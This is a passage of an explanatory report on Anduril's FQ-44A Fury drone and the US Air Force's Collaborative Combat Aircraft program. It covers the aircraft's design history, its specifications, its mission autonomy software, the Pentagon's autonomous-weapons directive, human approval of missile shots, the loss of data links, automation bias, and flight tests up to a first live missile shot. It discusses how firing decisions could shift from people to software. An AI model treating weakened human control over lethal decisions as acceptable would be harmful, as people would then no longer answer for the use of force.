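# Anduril's Fury drone and the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program

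## What is the Fury, and how did the Air Force come to choose it?

The Fury is an uncrewed jet that Anduril Industries, a Californian defence company founded in 2017, builds for the US Air Force. It is roughly half the size of an F-16 fighter, with one engine and no cockpit. It uses a runway and carries air-to-air missiles. The Air Force wants it to fly into combat beside crewed fighters such as the F-22 and the F-35. Its software would fly it, while people would give it tasks and decide when it may fire. The Air Force calls such a drone a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which is also the name of the program that buys them. General Atomics, the maker of the Predator and Reaper drones, builds the other aircraft in the program's first round, the FQ-42A Vengeance.

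### Why the Air Force wants drone wingmen

The Air Force has fewer aircraft than it had in the 1990s, partly because they cost so much to develop, buy and operate. China has developed long-range missiles and air defences that make it dangerous for US fighters to come close. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, officials hope to respond with a drone that costs about a third as much as a crewed fighter. More aircraft could then carry sensors and weapons forward, and confuse or overwhelm the defences, without putting more pilots at risk.

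The Air Force first wanted the drones to carry extra missiles. A stealth fighter has to carry its weapons inside the fuselage to stay hard to see on radar, and the space there is small. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril and General Atomics to Develop New Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, Lt. Gen. Richard Moore, then the service's head of plans, said the drones' first job was to "add additional rails to the formations that we send forward", a rail being the fitting from which a missile launches. Jamming, reconnaissance and dogfighting could wait for later versions. The Air Force based its planning figure of 1,000 drones on two for each of about 500 crewed fighters (300 F-35As and 200 of a new fighter then in development).

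Crews on the ground fly the Predator and the Reaper over a data link. A CCA receives an order and works out the flying for itself, so the Air Force calls it "semi-autonomous". Unlike a missile, which flies only once, a CCA is meant to launch its missiles, return to base and fly again. Commanders might still accept losing a few, and for years the industry called such aircraft "attritable", meaning cheap enough to risk but capable enough to be worth sending. By 2023 officials preferred "affordable", but *The Rise Of Fury*, a long history of the aircraft on the military news site TWZ, found that term just as loosely defined.

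Skyborg, a forerunner of CCA, was an Air Force project to put artificial intelligence into inexpensive jet drones that would accompany fighters. In July 2020, according to Host's *US Air Force awards Skyborg prototyping contracts*, the service signed up Boeing, General Atomics, Kratos and Northrop Grumman to compete for up to $400 million in later orders. That September it added nine more organisations, including Blue Force Technologies, the small company then designing the Fury. The Air Force later listed Skyborg as one of the "technology feeders" for CCA, along with an Australian drone program and a Pentagon research project on automated air combat. In 2023 the research project flew a modified, software-controlled F-16 in a mock dogfight against a crewed one.

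### From training target to combat aircraft

Blue Force Technologies, of North Carolina, made carbon-fibre structures for other aircraft companies. Andrew Van Timmeren, a former F-22 pilot who became a vice president of the company, told TWZ that it pitched the Air Force a fighter-like drone called Grackle in the late 2010s. Grackle would fly very low and mainly gather intelligence. The officers had no requirement for it, but someone from the briefing asked the company afterwards whether it had thought about "adversary air".

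Adversary air means playing the enemy in training. Blue Force estimated that the Air Force alone needed around 100,000 such sorties a year, and the contractors who flew many of them used old jets that could not imitate a modern stealth fighter. Grackle became REDmedium, a drone for this market, which then became the Fury. Van Timmeren wanted it to "look, act, and smell like a fifth-generation fighter", especially China's J-20. Cost was a large part of the pitch, and Blue Force aimed for less than $5,000 per flight hour, compared with about $36,000 for an F-35A. The Fury was also meant to provide two 40-minute periods of mock combat per flight, farther from base, while a typical contractor's jet provided 20 minutes in a flight of a little over an hour.

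The owners first paid for the work from the company's profits and from small contracts with AFWERX, the Air Force's technology incubator. In March 2022 AFWERX agreed to a larger deal, initially worth $9 million and capped at $50 million, and the Air Force Research Laboratory brought the Fury into a program called Bandit. Blue Force had an "iron bird", a welded steel frame holding real actuators and computers, where engineers could test how the parts worked together, but no flying prototype. In January 2023 the company announced a successful ground test of part of the propulsion system. In May the X-62A, an F-16 that can mimic the handling of other aircraft, took commands from the Fury's ground station and turned as the Fury would, while the pilots on board kept their hands off the controls.

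In 2023 the Air Force, the Fury's main backer, cancelled its requirement for an uncrewed adversary aircraft for training and dropped the Fury with it, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies*. The design had already passed its critical design review, the last check before construction. Anduril (2023) then announced on 7 September that it had bought Blue Force for an undisclosed sum. At the time, the Air Force was planning to buy 1,000 combat drones. Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, called the Fury "a mature aircraft" in Washington Technology's *Anduril buys drone maker amid Pentagon push for autonomous aircraft* (2023). That description fit the drawings and ground tests but overstated the maturity of the aircraft itself, which had never flown.

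Anduril was known for software and smaller drones. Earlier in 2023 it had launched Lattice for Mission Autonomy, its software for directing teams of uncrewed vehicles, and it now had a large, fast jet to run it on. It also gained about 90 employees and two sites near Raleigh where they could build composite airframes. Blue Force gave up its name and became a division of Anduril, but its engineers got the money to reach a first flight and a parent company that could bid for a far bigger program than adversary training.

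Much of the training drone's design carried over to the wingman role. An aircraft that imitates a stealth fighter has to be fast and agile and return a small radar echo, and those qualities are also useful in a wingman. Blue Force had chosen an engine from a family common in business jets, so spare parts and mechanics were easy to find. The nose could take different radars, infrared sensors or jammers, and the mission computer could run whatever autonomy software the government preferred. The company expected one person to supervise four to eight aircraft at once.

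The Fury's obvious shortcoming was its lack of weapons. An aggressor aircraft only simulates firing them, and the Fury's 400-pound internal payload was for electronics. Before the sale, Blue Force had begun to look beyond the aggressor role. At a 2022 trade show, it displayed artwork of a related design with a new V-shaped tail and missiles under the wings. However, TWZ's *General Atomics, Anduril Move Ahead In Collaborative Combat Aircraft Drone Program (Updated)* noted that the CCA entry Anduril revealed looked very close to the original Fury.

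The aircraft's shape had to change less than the way people would control it. In the training version, an operator on the ground would load prepared "plays", like a coach's, and the console would have data on every aircraft taking part. In combat, enemy aircraft would not supply that data. Brose told TWZ that the hard part of a combat system would be keeping the drones connected to one another while links and whole aircraft dropped out of the network.

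### The competition

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, made CCA one of his priorities in 2022. In January 2024 the service confirmed that it had five companies under contract. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The 5 Firms Selected to Build the Air Force’s Fleet* listed them as Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Anduril and General Atomics. The work must have begun in 2023, because General Atomics' *GA-ASI Selected to Build CCA for AFLCMC* (2024) mentions a six-month first phase that ended with a preliminary design review early in 2024.

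Those contracts contained options, which let the Air Force pay for a further stage of work. On 24 April 2024 it exercised two of them, for Anduril and General Atomics. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*, the money covered the detailed design, manufacture and testing of "production representative test articles", which are aircraft close enough to the intended production model for the test results to apply to it. The awards did not include an order for a fleet, and the announcement did not compare the five designs or give a technical reason for preferring these two.

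Money probably decided how many companies went forward. Kendall had said in February that he would prefer three, but that this would be difficult unless the companies shared the cost. Industry was wary of doing so after heavy losses on fixed-price development. The day before the announcement, Jim Taiclet, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, told investors that the government should expect to pay a "risk premium" on contracts for technology that does not exist yet.

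The three losing companies stayed in a pool of over 20 suppliers that could compete for Increment 2, the program's next round. They could also bid to produce Increment 1 aircraft, though "at their own expense", an Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Officials had talked for some time about separating design from production, so that a company that could design a good aircraft but not mass-produce it could still take part. Anduril was in that position in 2024, when it had no large aircraft factory.

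Both winners had passed critical design review by November 2024, Janes reported. Before awarding the production contracts in June 2026, the Air Force went back to all five original bidders and then chose the same two, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The competition was formally open, but those two had spent the previous two years designing, building and flying their aircraft with Air Force money. Northrop Grumman has since returned with a different design, Talon Blue, which had flown by early October 2026 and with which the company hopes to win later CCA orders, according to *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026).

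### What YFQ-44A means

In March 2025 the Air Force gave the two prototypes official designations. Anduril's became the YFQ-44A, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft* explains each part:

- **Y**: a prototype
- **F**: fighter, the basic mission
- **Q**: an uncrewed aircraft
- **44**: the design number
- **A**: the first version of that design

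The F in the Fury's designation drew the attention. Gen. David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, pointed out that no uncrewed aircraft had received a fighter designation before, though he granted that it "may be just symbolic". Blue Force had anticipated the F years earlier, when it showed a Fury nose section marked "YFQ-XX". The number 44 is out of sequence for both fighters and drones, and *Anduril FQ-44 Fury* (Parsch, 2025), an entry in a specialist directory, lists the reason as unknown.

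In June 2026, the Air Force ordered the aircraft into production and changed its designation from YFQ-44A to FQ-44A. "Fury" was still only the company's name for it. Troy Meink, Kendall's successor, made the name official on 14 September 2026, according to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Names CCAs as FQ-42 “Vengeance” and FQ-44 “Fury”*. General Atomics had been calling its aircraft Dark Merlin since February, but the Air Force replaced that name with Vengeance.

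### Size, performance and weapons

Most of the figures given for the Fury come from Blue Force's targets for the training drone. In September 2023, before it entered the design for CCA and well before the aircraft first flew, Anduril said the expected size and performance had not changed. Parsch gives some of the same numbers for the YFQ-44A and labels them estimates.

| | Figure | Whose figure |
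|---|---|---|
| Length | about 20 ft (6.1 m) | Company target; Parsch's estimate |
| Wingspan | about 17 ft (5.2 m) | Company target; Parsch's estimate |
| Maximum take-off weight | about 5,000 lb (2,270 kg) | Company target, training version |
| Engine | one Williams FJ44-4M turbofan, 4,000 lb of thrust | Company plan, training version |
| Top speed | about Mach 0.95 | Company target; Parsch's estimate |
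| Ceiling | 50,000 ft (15,200 m) | Company target; Parsch's estimate |
| Turning loads | 9 g briefly, 4.5 g sustained at about 20,000 ft | Company target |
| Range and endurance | two 40-minute combat periods 150 nautical miles from base; just over four hours in the air, plus an hour's reserve | Company target, training version |
| Missiles | AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile | Official: Air Force photograph of a test flight |

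The weight of 5,000 pounds is the most doubtful figure. The combat version may well be heavier, because two AIM-120 missiles, at roughly 350 pounds each, exceed the whole payload that Blue Force had planned for. At 5,000 pounds, the aircraft would have 0.8 pounds of thrust for every pound of weight, which is plenty for hard turns. Its top speed is just below the speed of sound because, as Blue Force's president Scott Bledsoe explained in 2021, the engines then in production in that thrust class were all designed for business jets.

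The training range figure is for a practice sortie, so it doesn't indicate how far an armed Fury could fly and still return. Military Periscope's *Anduril’s FQ-44 Advances to Production* (2026) reports that Anduril describes the production aircraft as having long range, a large combat radius and the ability to use short runways.

The Fury may eventually carry more types of weapons. *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions* (Newdick, 2026) describes images from September 2026 that show a Fury with air-to-ground munitions. A fit check establishes that a weapon physically fits on the aircraft, and a separate, later test establishes whether the aircraft can release it safely in flight.

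### How it differs from the FQ-42A

The FQ-42A descends from the XQ-67A, a drone that General Atomics built for the Air Force Research Laboratory to carry sensors ahead of crewed aircraft. The XQ-67A first flew in February 2024. The laboratory wanted a common core, something like a car's chassis, on which a manufacturer could build several types of aircraft. The Congressional Research Service notes that the XQ-67A emphasised endurance over speed and manoeuvrability. Blue Force needed nearly the opposite from a drone meant to imitate the J-20. General Atomics then reworked the shape for more speed and agility, so the FQ-42A's ancestry suggests, but does not prove, that it favours endurance more than the Fury does.

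The FQ-42A has a long body, slender wings, a V-shaped tail and an air intake on its back, while the Fury looks more like a small conventional fighter, with swept wings, a single upright fin and the intake under its belly. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, saw this variety as an advantage of buying both, because the Air Force can use them in different ways and trouble with one design would not necessarily stop the program.

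The FQ-42A also has an internal weapons bay, while the Fury carries its missiles outside, where they add drag and show up on radar. The F-35 avoids these problems by carrying its missiles inside its fuselage, but that limits how many it can hold.

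## Who controls the aircraft, and who decides to fire?

The Air Force plans to control the Fury and the Vengeance in the same way, with a person directing two layers of software. The lower layer, flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft stable and on course and handles take-off and landing. The upper layer, mission autonomy, turns the person's tactical order into manoeuvres and tasks. The person sets the goal, and under the Air Force's stated rule, only that person can decide to release a weapon.

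Shield AI's Hivemind, a mission autonomy product, has already flown on the Fury. Bradley (2026), a retired F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI, calls it an "AI pilot" in *Beyond the Airframe*. Shield AI (2026) says that an ordinary autopilot follows a route planned beforehand, while Hivemind can change the route, coordinate tactics with other aircraft and react to the unexpected. So a pilot who sends a Fury to intercept something would normally leave its turns, speed and altitude to the software.

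### Software from one company, aircraft from another

If a combat aircraft's maker also controls its software, the Air Force has to go back to that company for every change. The service hopes to avoid this with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard. Mission autonomy software written to the standard should run on any aircraft built to it, even if different companies made them. The Air Force calls this "software sold separately" in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Hivemind's flights on an Anduril aircraft are direct evidence that the separation can work.

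Bradley estimates that a software upgrade could take weeks, while new hardware takes years. That is a supplier's estimate, and it is probably more accurate for the programming than for the testing. Pentagon policy requires testers to check that a weapon's critical safety features still work after any change to its software.

The winning software may also spread beyond the Air Force. In Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026), Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the service's fighter purchases, described an agreement with the Navy, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command to share a baseline for autonomy, A-GRA and the data link.

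On 17 June 2026, the day it ordered the aircraft into production, the Air Force also set up a pool of six mission autonomy suppliers: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It can buy licences from any of them over the next six years. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money straight away for the first of two six-month competitive phases. That phase should end around mid-December 2026. The Air Force will then decide which companies to fund for the second, and it plans to choose a primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027.

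The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its crews a combat capability they need, judged partly by the crews' own feedback. This gives suppliers a good reason to listen to pilots. Whether they also have a reason to make the software cautious depends on what the Air Force measures, since software that proposes more shots could look more capable than software that holds back on doubtful targets.

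Trevithick pointed out that Anduril is the only company with CCA contracts for both hardware and software. General Atomics builds the Vengeance and belongs to the software pool, but it did not get one of the funded options. Anduril says that its mission autonomy software, Lattice, fully complies with A-GRA and can run on every Increment 1 aircraft. If Lattice wins, Anduril would supply the software for its rival's aircraft as well as its own. The Air Force would then rely heavily on one company, which it hoped to avoid, although it could still turn to the rest of the pool.

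### From the order to the missile

In a test, an F-22 pilot has controlled a Fury from the cockpit. Suppose that an F-22 pilot in combat detects a group of enemy fighters and sends a Fury, flying ahead, to intercept them. Mission autonomy chooses a path and a firing position, and flight autonomy moves the control surfaces. As the Fury approaches, its software might track the enemy aircraft, help identify them and rank them as targets. The pilot picks one and approves the shot. A data link carries the approval to the Fury, which launches an AIM-120 missile. In the last part of its flight, the missile guides itself with its own small radar, as it does when a crewed fighter fires it.

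The Air Force has documented the end of this sequence better than the middle. Its engineers first flew the Fury with inert missiles, then checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's weapon commands precisely. In July 2026 the Fury fired an AIM-120 at a "digital target", meaning there was no real aircraft to hit. The Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons", and said the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

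The service did not say in that announcement whether the operator was in a cockpit or on the ground, what the operator saw before approving the shot, how long an approval lasts, or how the software chooses a manoeuvre. Without those details, the promise could cover an operator who approves a shot as soon as prompted, without carefully examining the target.

Gen. Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programs, spoke more loosely in the same announcement, saying the tests showed that CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". He may have meant that the pilot approves one missile against one target and the software handles the steps that follow. But the phrase could also mean that the pilot names a group of aircraft and an area in advance, and the Fury fires when it finds them there. A human decides in both cases, but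 in the second may do so minutes before launch, without seeing the situation at the moment the missile is fired. The promise about weapon release fits the first meaning better.

### What the Pentagon's rules allow

The promise is stricter than the policy behind it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". That phrase never appears in the directive, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that it was also absent from the previous version. "Appropriate" has no fixed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in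 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once it is activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. The group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a certain type. Once the operator has selected the targets, the software may track them, rank them and determine the "timing of when to fire".

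A pilot could therefore tell a Fury to attack four particular fighters and let it decide when to shoot at each one. The Fury would still be semi-autonomous under the directive, but this would be hard to reconcile with the Air Force's promise. So the Air Force has chosen to make that promise, and could relax it considerably without breaking Pentagon policy.

The classification also determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before a unit uses them in operations. The officials check, among other things, the testing against enemy countermeasures and the legal review. A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode does not need these approvals, but the department must record why.

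Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review. One exemption covers supervised systems that protect crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. A CCA that shot down missiles heading for an F-22 might qualify. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report such waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Little about the reviews themselves has been public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons go through them.

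In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. The deadline has passed, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have replaced it without much notice. The memorandum calls for AI that people can steer and control, but also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so it gives little indication of whether the rules on firing will loosen.

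### When the data link fails

The Air Force says that a human operator commands the aircraft "at all times". An enemy would try to prevent this by jamming the link. Anduril's Chris Brose has called dropped connections the hard part of a combat system, and Bradley describes Hivemind as software for places where "the datalink goes dark". The Air Force could still keep its promise if a Fury that lost contact kept flying and avoided threats but held its fire.

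If a pilot had approved a target before the link failed, the directive would let the Fury attack it, because a human had selected it. If the Fury picked a new target on its own, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version of the directive explicitly barred armed drones that lost communications from attacking any target an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version drops that rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to much the same limit. If a weapon cannot complete an attack as its operator intended, the 2023 version also requires it to break off or get further instructions, and without a link the Fury could only break off.

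This is the safer behaviour, but it means an enemy could neutralise an armed wingman by jamming its link. Controlling it from a nearby fighter reduces that risk, because a short link between two aircraft is harder to jam than a long one to a distant ground station. But if links failed often, commanders would be tempted to approve targets earlier and in larger groups, leaving more time between the human decision and the firing.

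### When the pilot is busy

Even with a perfect link, a pilot might approve whatever the software proposes without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A CCA pilot may be flying a fighter, avoiding missiles and watching several drones at once. Blue Force once expected one person to supervise four to eight Furies.

Shield AI replies that Hivemind will reduce the operator's workload. This is plausible for flying, because a pilot who does not have to steer the drone can focus more on the target. But pilots also learn what is happening around them by manoeuvring and working their sensors. If the software does that work, the pilot may have less reason to doubt its conclusion.

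The directive requires trained operators, feedback on the system's status, and displays that clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of aircraft per person. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House Armed Services Committee has asked for a briefing on the controls that CCA pilots will use. A more direct check would be to give pilots some wrong targets during a hard fight in a simulator and count how many they reject.

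### Pressure to let the software decide

The same Congressional Research Service briefing raises the possibility that future CCA will respond to changes in battle "faster and more effectively" than people can. Congress may then have to weigh the benefits and risks of relying more on autonomy. If an opponent's drones fired without waiting for approval, the US could lose an aircraft in the seconds a pilot took to decide.

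Anduril's smaller Altius drone shows that the human role in an attack can depend largely on policy. According to Just Security, Altius drones running Lattice can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack among themselves. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator has to decide whether the drone attacks or breaks off. The company and its customers could change that procedure without designing a new drone. This does not establish that the Fury, a different aircraft, has the same abilities. But the Air Force also describes its rule for CCA as a principle of the program, and a later chief of staff could change it.

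Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, defended autonomous weapons in a 2025 interview on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. He argued that the real choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, and that there is nothing moral about a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. His argument works well against land mines, but it is weaker for the Fury, where the alternative to software that fires by itself is a pilot who decides with the software's help. To extend the argument to CCA, Luckey would need evidence that the software alone makes fewer mistakes than the pilot and software together.

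Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious. Anthropic refused this year to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that today's frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He was talking about large general-purpose models, which the Pentagon is not publicly known to use in autonomous weapons. His objection would apply directly to CCA only if a supplier built the aircraft's mission autonomy on such a model.

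Other critics want legal limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), with a Harvard Law School clinic, called for open reviews under the directive, few waivers, and a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of governments also want regulation or a ban. Such a treaty might not affect a Fury whose pilot must approve every shot, but it could stop the Air Force from dropping that requirement later.

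### Who answers for a mistake

If a Fury shoots down a friendly aircraft after a pilot approves the shot, the pilot may have been careless, the mission autonomy software may have labelled the target wrongly, or a sensor from another supplier may have failed. Separating the software from the airframe makes a bad program easier to replace, but it also adds companies that can blame one another.

The directive places the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, so in principle a human is always answerable. This is hardest to apply when the situation changes after the approval. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved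 the original target is responsible if it attacks unlawfully. Fighters scatter far faster than tanks and can soon be mixed up with other aircraft. The problem mostly goes away if pilots approve each shot just before launch, but it could come up within a minute if they approve a whole group of targets in advance.

Human approval does not rule out friendly fire either. In June, US Senator Gallego of Arizona asked the Pentagon how a directive rewritten in 90 days would protect American troops from friendly fire by both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents.

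That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make it easier to reconstruct what went wrong. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central file of failures and near misses. The draft would also require that operators be able to step in or stop an attack. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that such weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

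## What have the flight tests shown?

In its first year of flying, from October 2025 to October 2026, the Fury took off and landed without anyone steering it, fired a missile at a virtual target, followed an F-22 pilot's orders and flew in formation with another Fury. It did most of these things in separate tests.

Almost every public account of the flights comes from the Air Force or the companies that make the aircraft and its software, all of which want the program to succeed. Their announcements are good evidence that a flight took place, but the announcements seldom include how many attempts it took or what went wrong.

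### The first flights

General Atomics flew first, when its YFQ-42A, the prototype of the Vengeance, took off in California on 27 August 2025. People operated it from a ground station, which the company described as a "crawl, walk, run" approach that let it avoid unnecessary risk and start collecting data quickly. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* outlined plans for further tests by the manufacturers, independent evaluations at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and assessments at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada by the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use and maintain the drones.

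The Fury first flew nine weeks later, on 31 October, from Anduril's site at Victorville, near Edwards. The Air Force released little about what the aircraft did or how long it flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Anduril said there was "no operator with a stick and throttle flying the aircraft behind the scenes". Someone monitored the Fury and could order an action "at the push of a button".

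On a first flight, a claim like this is mainly about flight autonomy, and it doesn't mean that the Fury could already carry out a combat task. Flight autonomy is impressive on a new jet's first flight, though autopilots have been landing airliners for decades.

Anduril's approach could also explain why it flew second. Both prototypes had started ground tests in May 2025. In September, Anduril officials said they were taking extra time on the software so that the first flight would be semi-autonomous, which they predicted would make later testing faster (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). The explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own account of why its rival flew first.

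The prediction has been fairly accurate. The Fury carried a missile within four months and fired one within nine, while the YFQ-42A had not been seen with a weapon by mid-July. But the YFQ-42A flew its own first semi-autonomous mission in February 2026 and later lost six weeks to a crash, so Anduril's early work on software can explain only part of the Fury's lead.

Anduril also said that it had gone from a "clean-sheet design" to a first flight in 556 days. That count starts on 23 April 2024, the day before the Air Force announced the contract. Blue Force had already been designing the Fury for years, so the figure measures the time from contract to flight, which is still quick for a combat jet.

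### Inert missiles and other companies' software

In February 2026 the Air Force began flying the Fury with an inert AIM-120 missile that stayed attached to the aircraft. Engineers use these "captive carry" flights to learn how a weapon's weight and drag affect the aircraft's structure and handling. The Air Force described the work as developmental and "not operational employment", according to *Anduril’s Fury Collaborative Combat Aircraft Is Now Flying With AIM-120 AMRAAM* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force expects to arm its operational drones with the AIM-260, a newer missile still in development, so it will probably need to repeat some of these tests.

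Shield AI's Hivemind software first flew on a Fury that month, over the Mojave Desert. Shield AI reported in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that the software completed every test point, including "mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors". The result is hard to interpret because the company did not say how many test points there were or what the behaviours involved. The mid-mission updates are more informative, because mission autonomy software has to handle changes of orders during a flight.

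General Atomics also tested another company's software. Its YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, carrying out commands from an operator on the ground, according to Air Force Times. By the end of February, two suppliers had each flown their software on another company's aircraft. Together, the flights are better evidence for the Air Force's plan to buy software separately than either would be alone, since one success might have come from an unusually good fit between two companies.

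### The Air Force takes a turn

In early April the Experimental Operations Unit led an exercise at Edwards that tested whether a military unit could run the Fury. Earlier flights had mostly tested whether the aircraft worked. The unit flew several sorties to try out procedures for operating, supplying and maintaining the aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme*. The U.S. Air Force said it wanted to let operators develop tactics early.

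Anduril's staff may have been involved even though the unit led the exercise. A photograph in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) shows "airmen and technicians" maintaining a Fury at Edwards that month, and a manufacturer would normally help maintain a prototype. The Air Force also connected the exercise with "contested environments", where an enemy can attack bases or jam communications. The procedures were designed for those conditions, but that is not evidence that anyone jammed the Fury during the exercise.

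### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April, at about 1 p.m., a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company stopped flying YFQ-42As but continued ground tests while it and the Air Force investigated the crash.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) blamed the mishap on "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". An autopilot needs both figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If they are wrong, it can pitch the nose too far up or down, and just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover. General Atomics has built drones for decades, but David Alexander, who runs its aircraft division, said the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype, according to Aviation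 Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

The YFQ-42A flew again on 20 May after a software fix, a day before the company announced it (Defense One, 2026). The Air Force's Col. Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He would rather lose a prototype during fast testing than find the fault in a war. That is a reasonable trade when nobody is on board. But the quick return to flight supports his argument better than the crash does, because more ground testing might have prevented the crash.

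The Fury was flying at Edwards two days after the accident. The Breaking Defense report mistakenly calls the crashed aircraft a YFQ-44A at one point. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anduril has lost a Fury. When Trevithick reviewed the progress of both types in June, the only crash he mentioned was that of the General Atomics aircraft.

### The first missile shot

The Air Force ordered both aircraft into production on 17 June, before either had fired a missile. In July, the Fury became the first American CCA to fire a live air-to-air missile, probably on the 10th, the date of an Air Force photograph of the aircraft over the Mojave.

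Mark Shushnar, Anduril's vice president of autonomous airpower, described the missile test in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). The Fury took off from Edwards, and Anduril's Lattice software received a "target track", a continuously updated estimate of a target's position and heading. An operator then ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired the missile.

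The aircraft, the missile and the order were real, but the target was digital. The test therefore showed that an operator's command could travel through Anduril's software to a live weapon, and that the weapon could leave the aircraft safely. It also put some strain on the flight autonomy, because firing the missile from under one wing suddenly made the Fury lighter and less evenly loaded. An Air Force picture shows it still flying afterwards, which is reassuring because a miscalculation of weight and balance had recently destroyed the other prototype.

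A digital target gives a missile's radar nothing to detect, so the shot could not show whether the missile would have hit an aircraft. The shot is also weak evidence of whether the Fury's own sensors can find an aircraft. Shushnar said that Lattice "ingested" the track, which suggests that the data came from outside the Fury.

Two foreign drones had already fired missiles at physical targets. Turkey's Kizilelma fired a Turkish missile at a target drone late in 2025. That December an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing builds, fired an AIM-120 and successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone. The Ghost Bat's test is the closer comparison because it used the same type of missile as the Fury's. Starting with a digital target is a sensible precaution, but the Fury's shot established less than the Ghost Bat's because it had no physical target.

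The YFQ-42A was further behind. In July the Air Force and General Atomics said it was on track for a live shot later in the year. In September Newdick reported on the Fury's air-to-ground munitions, which were still at the fit-check stage.

### Flying beside crewed fighters

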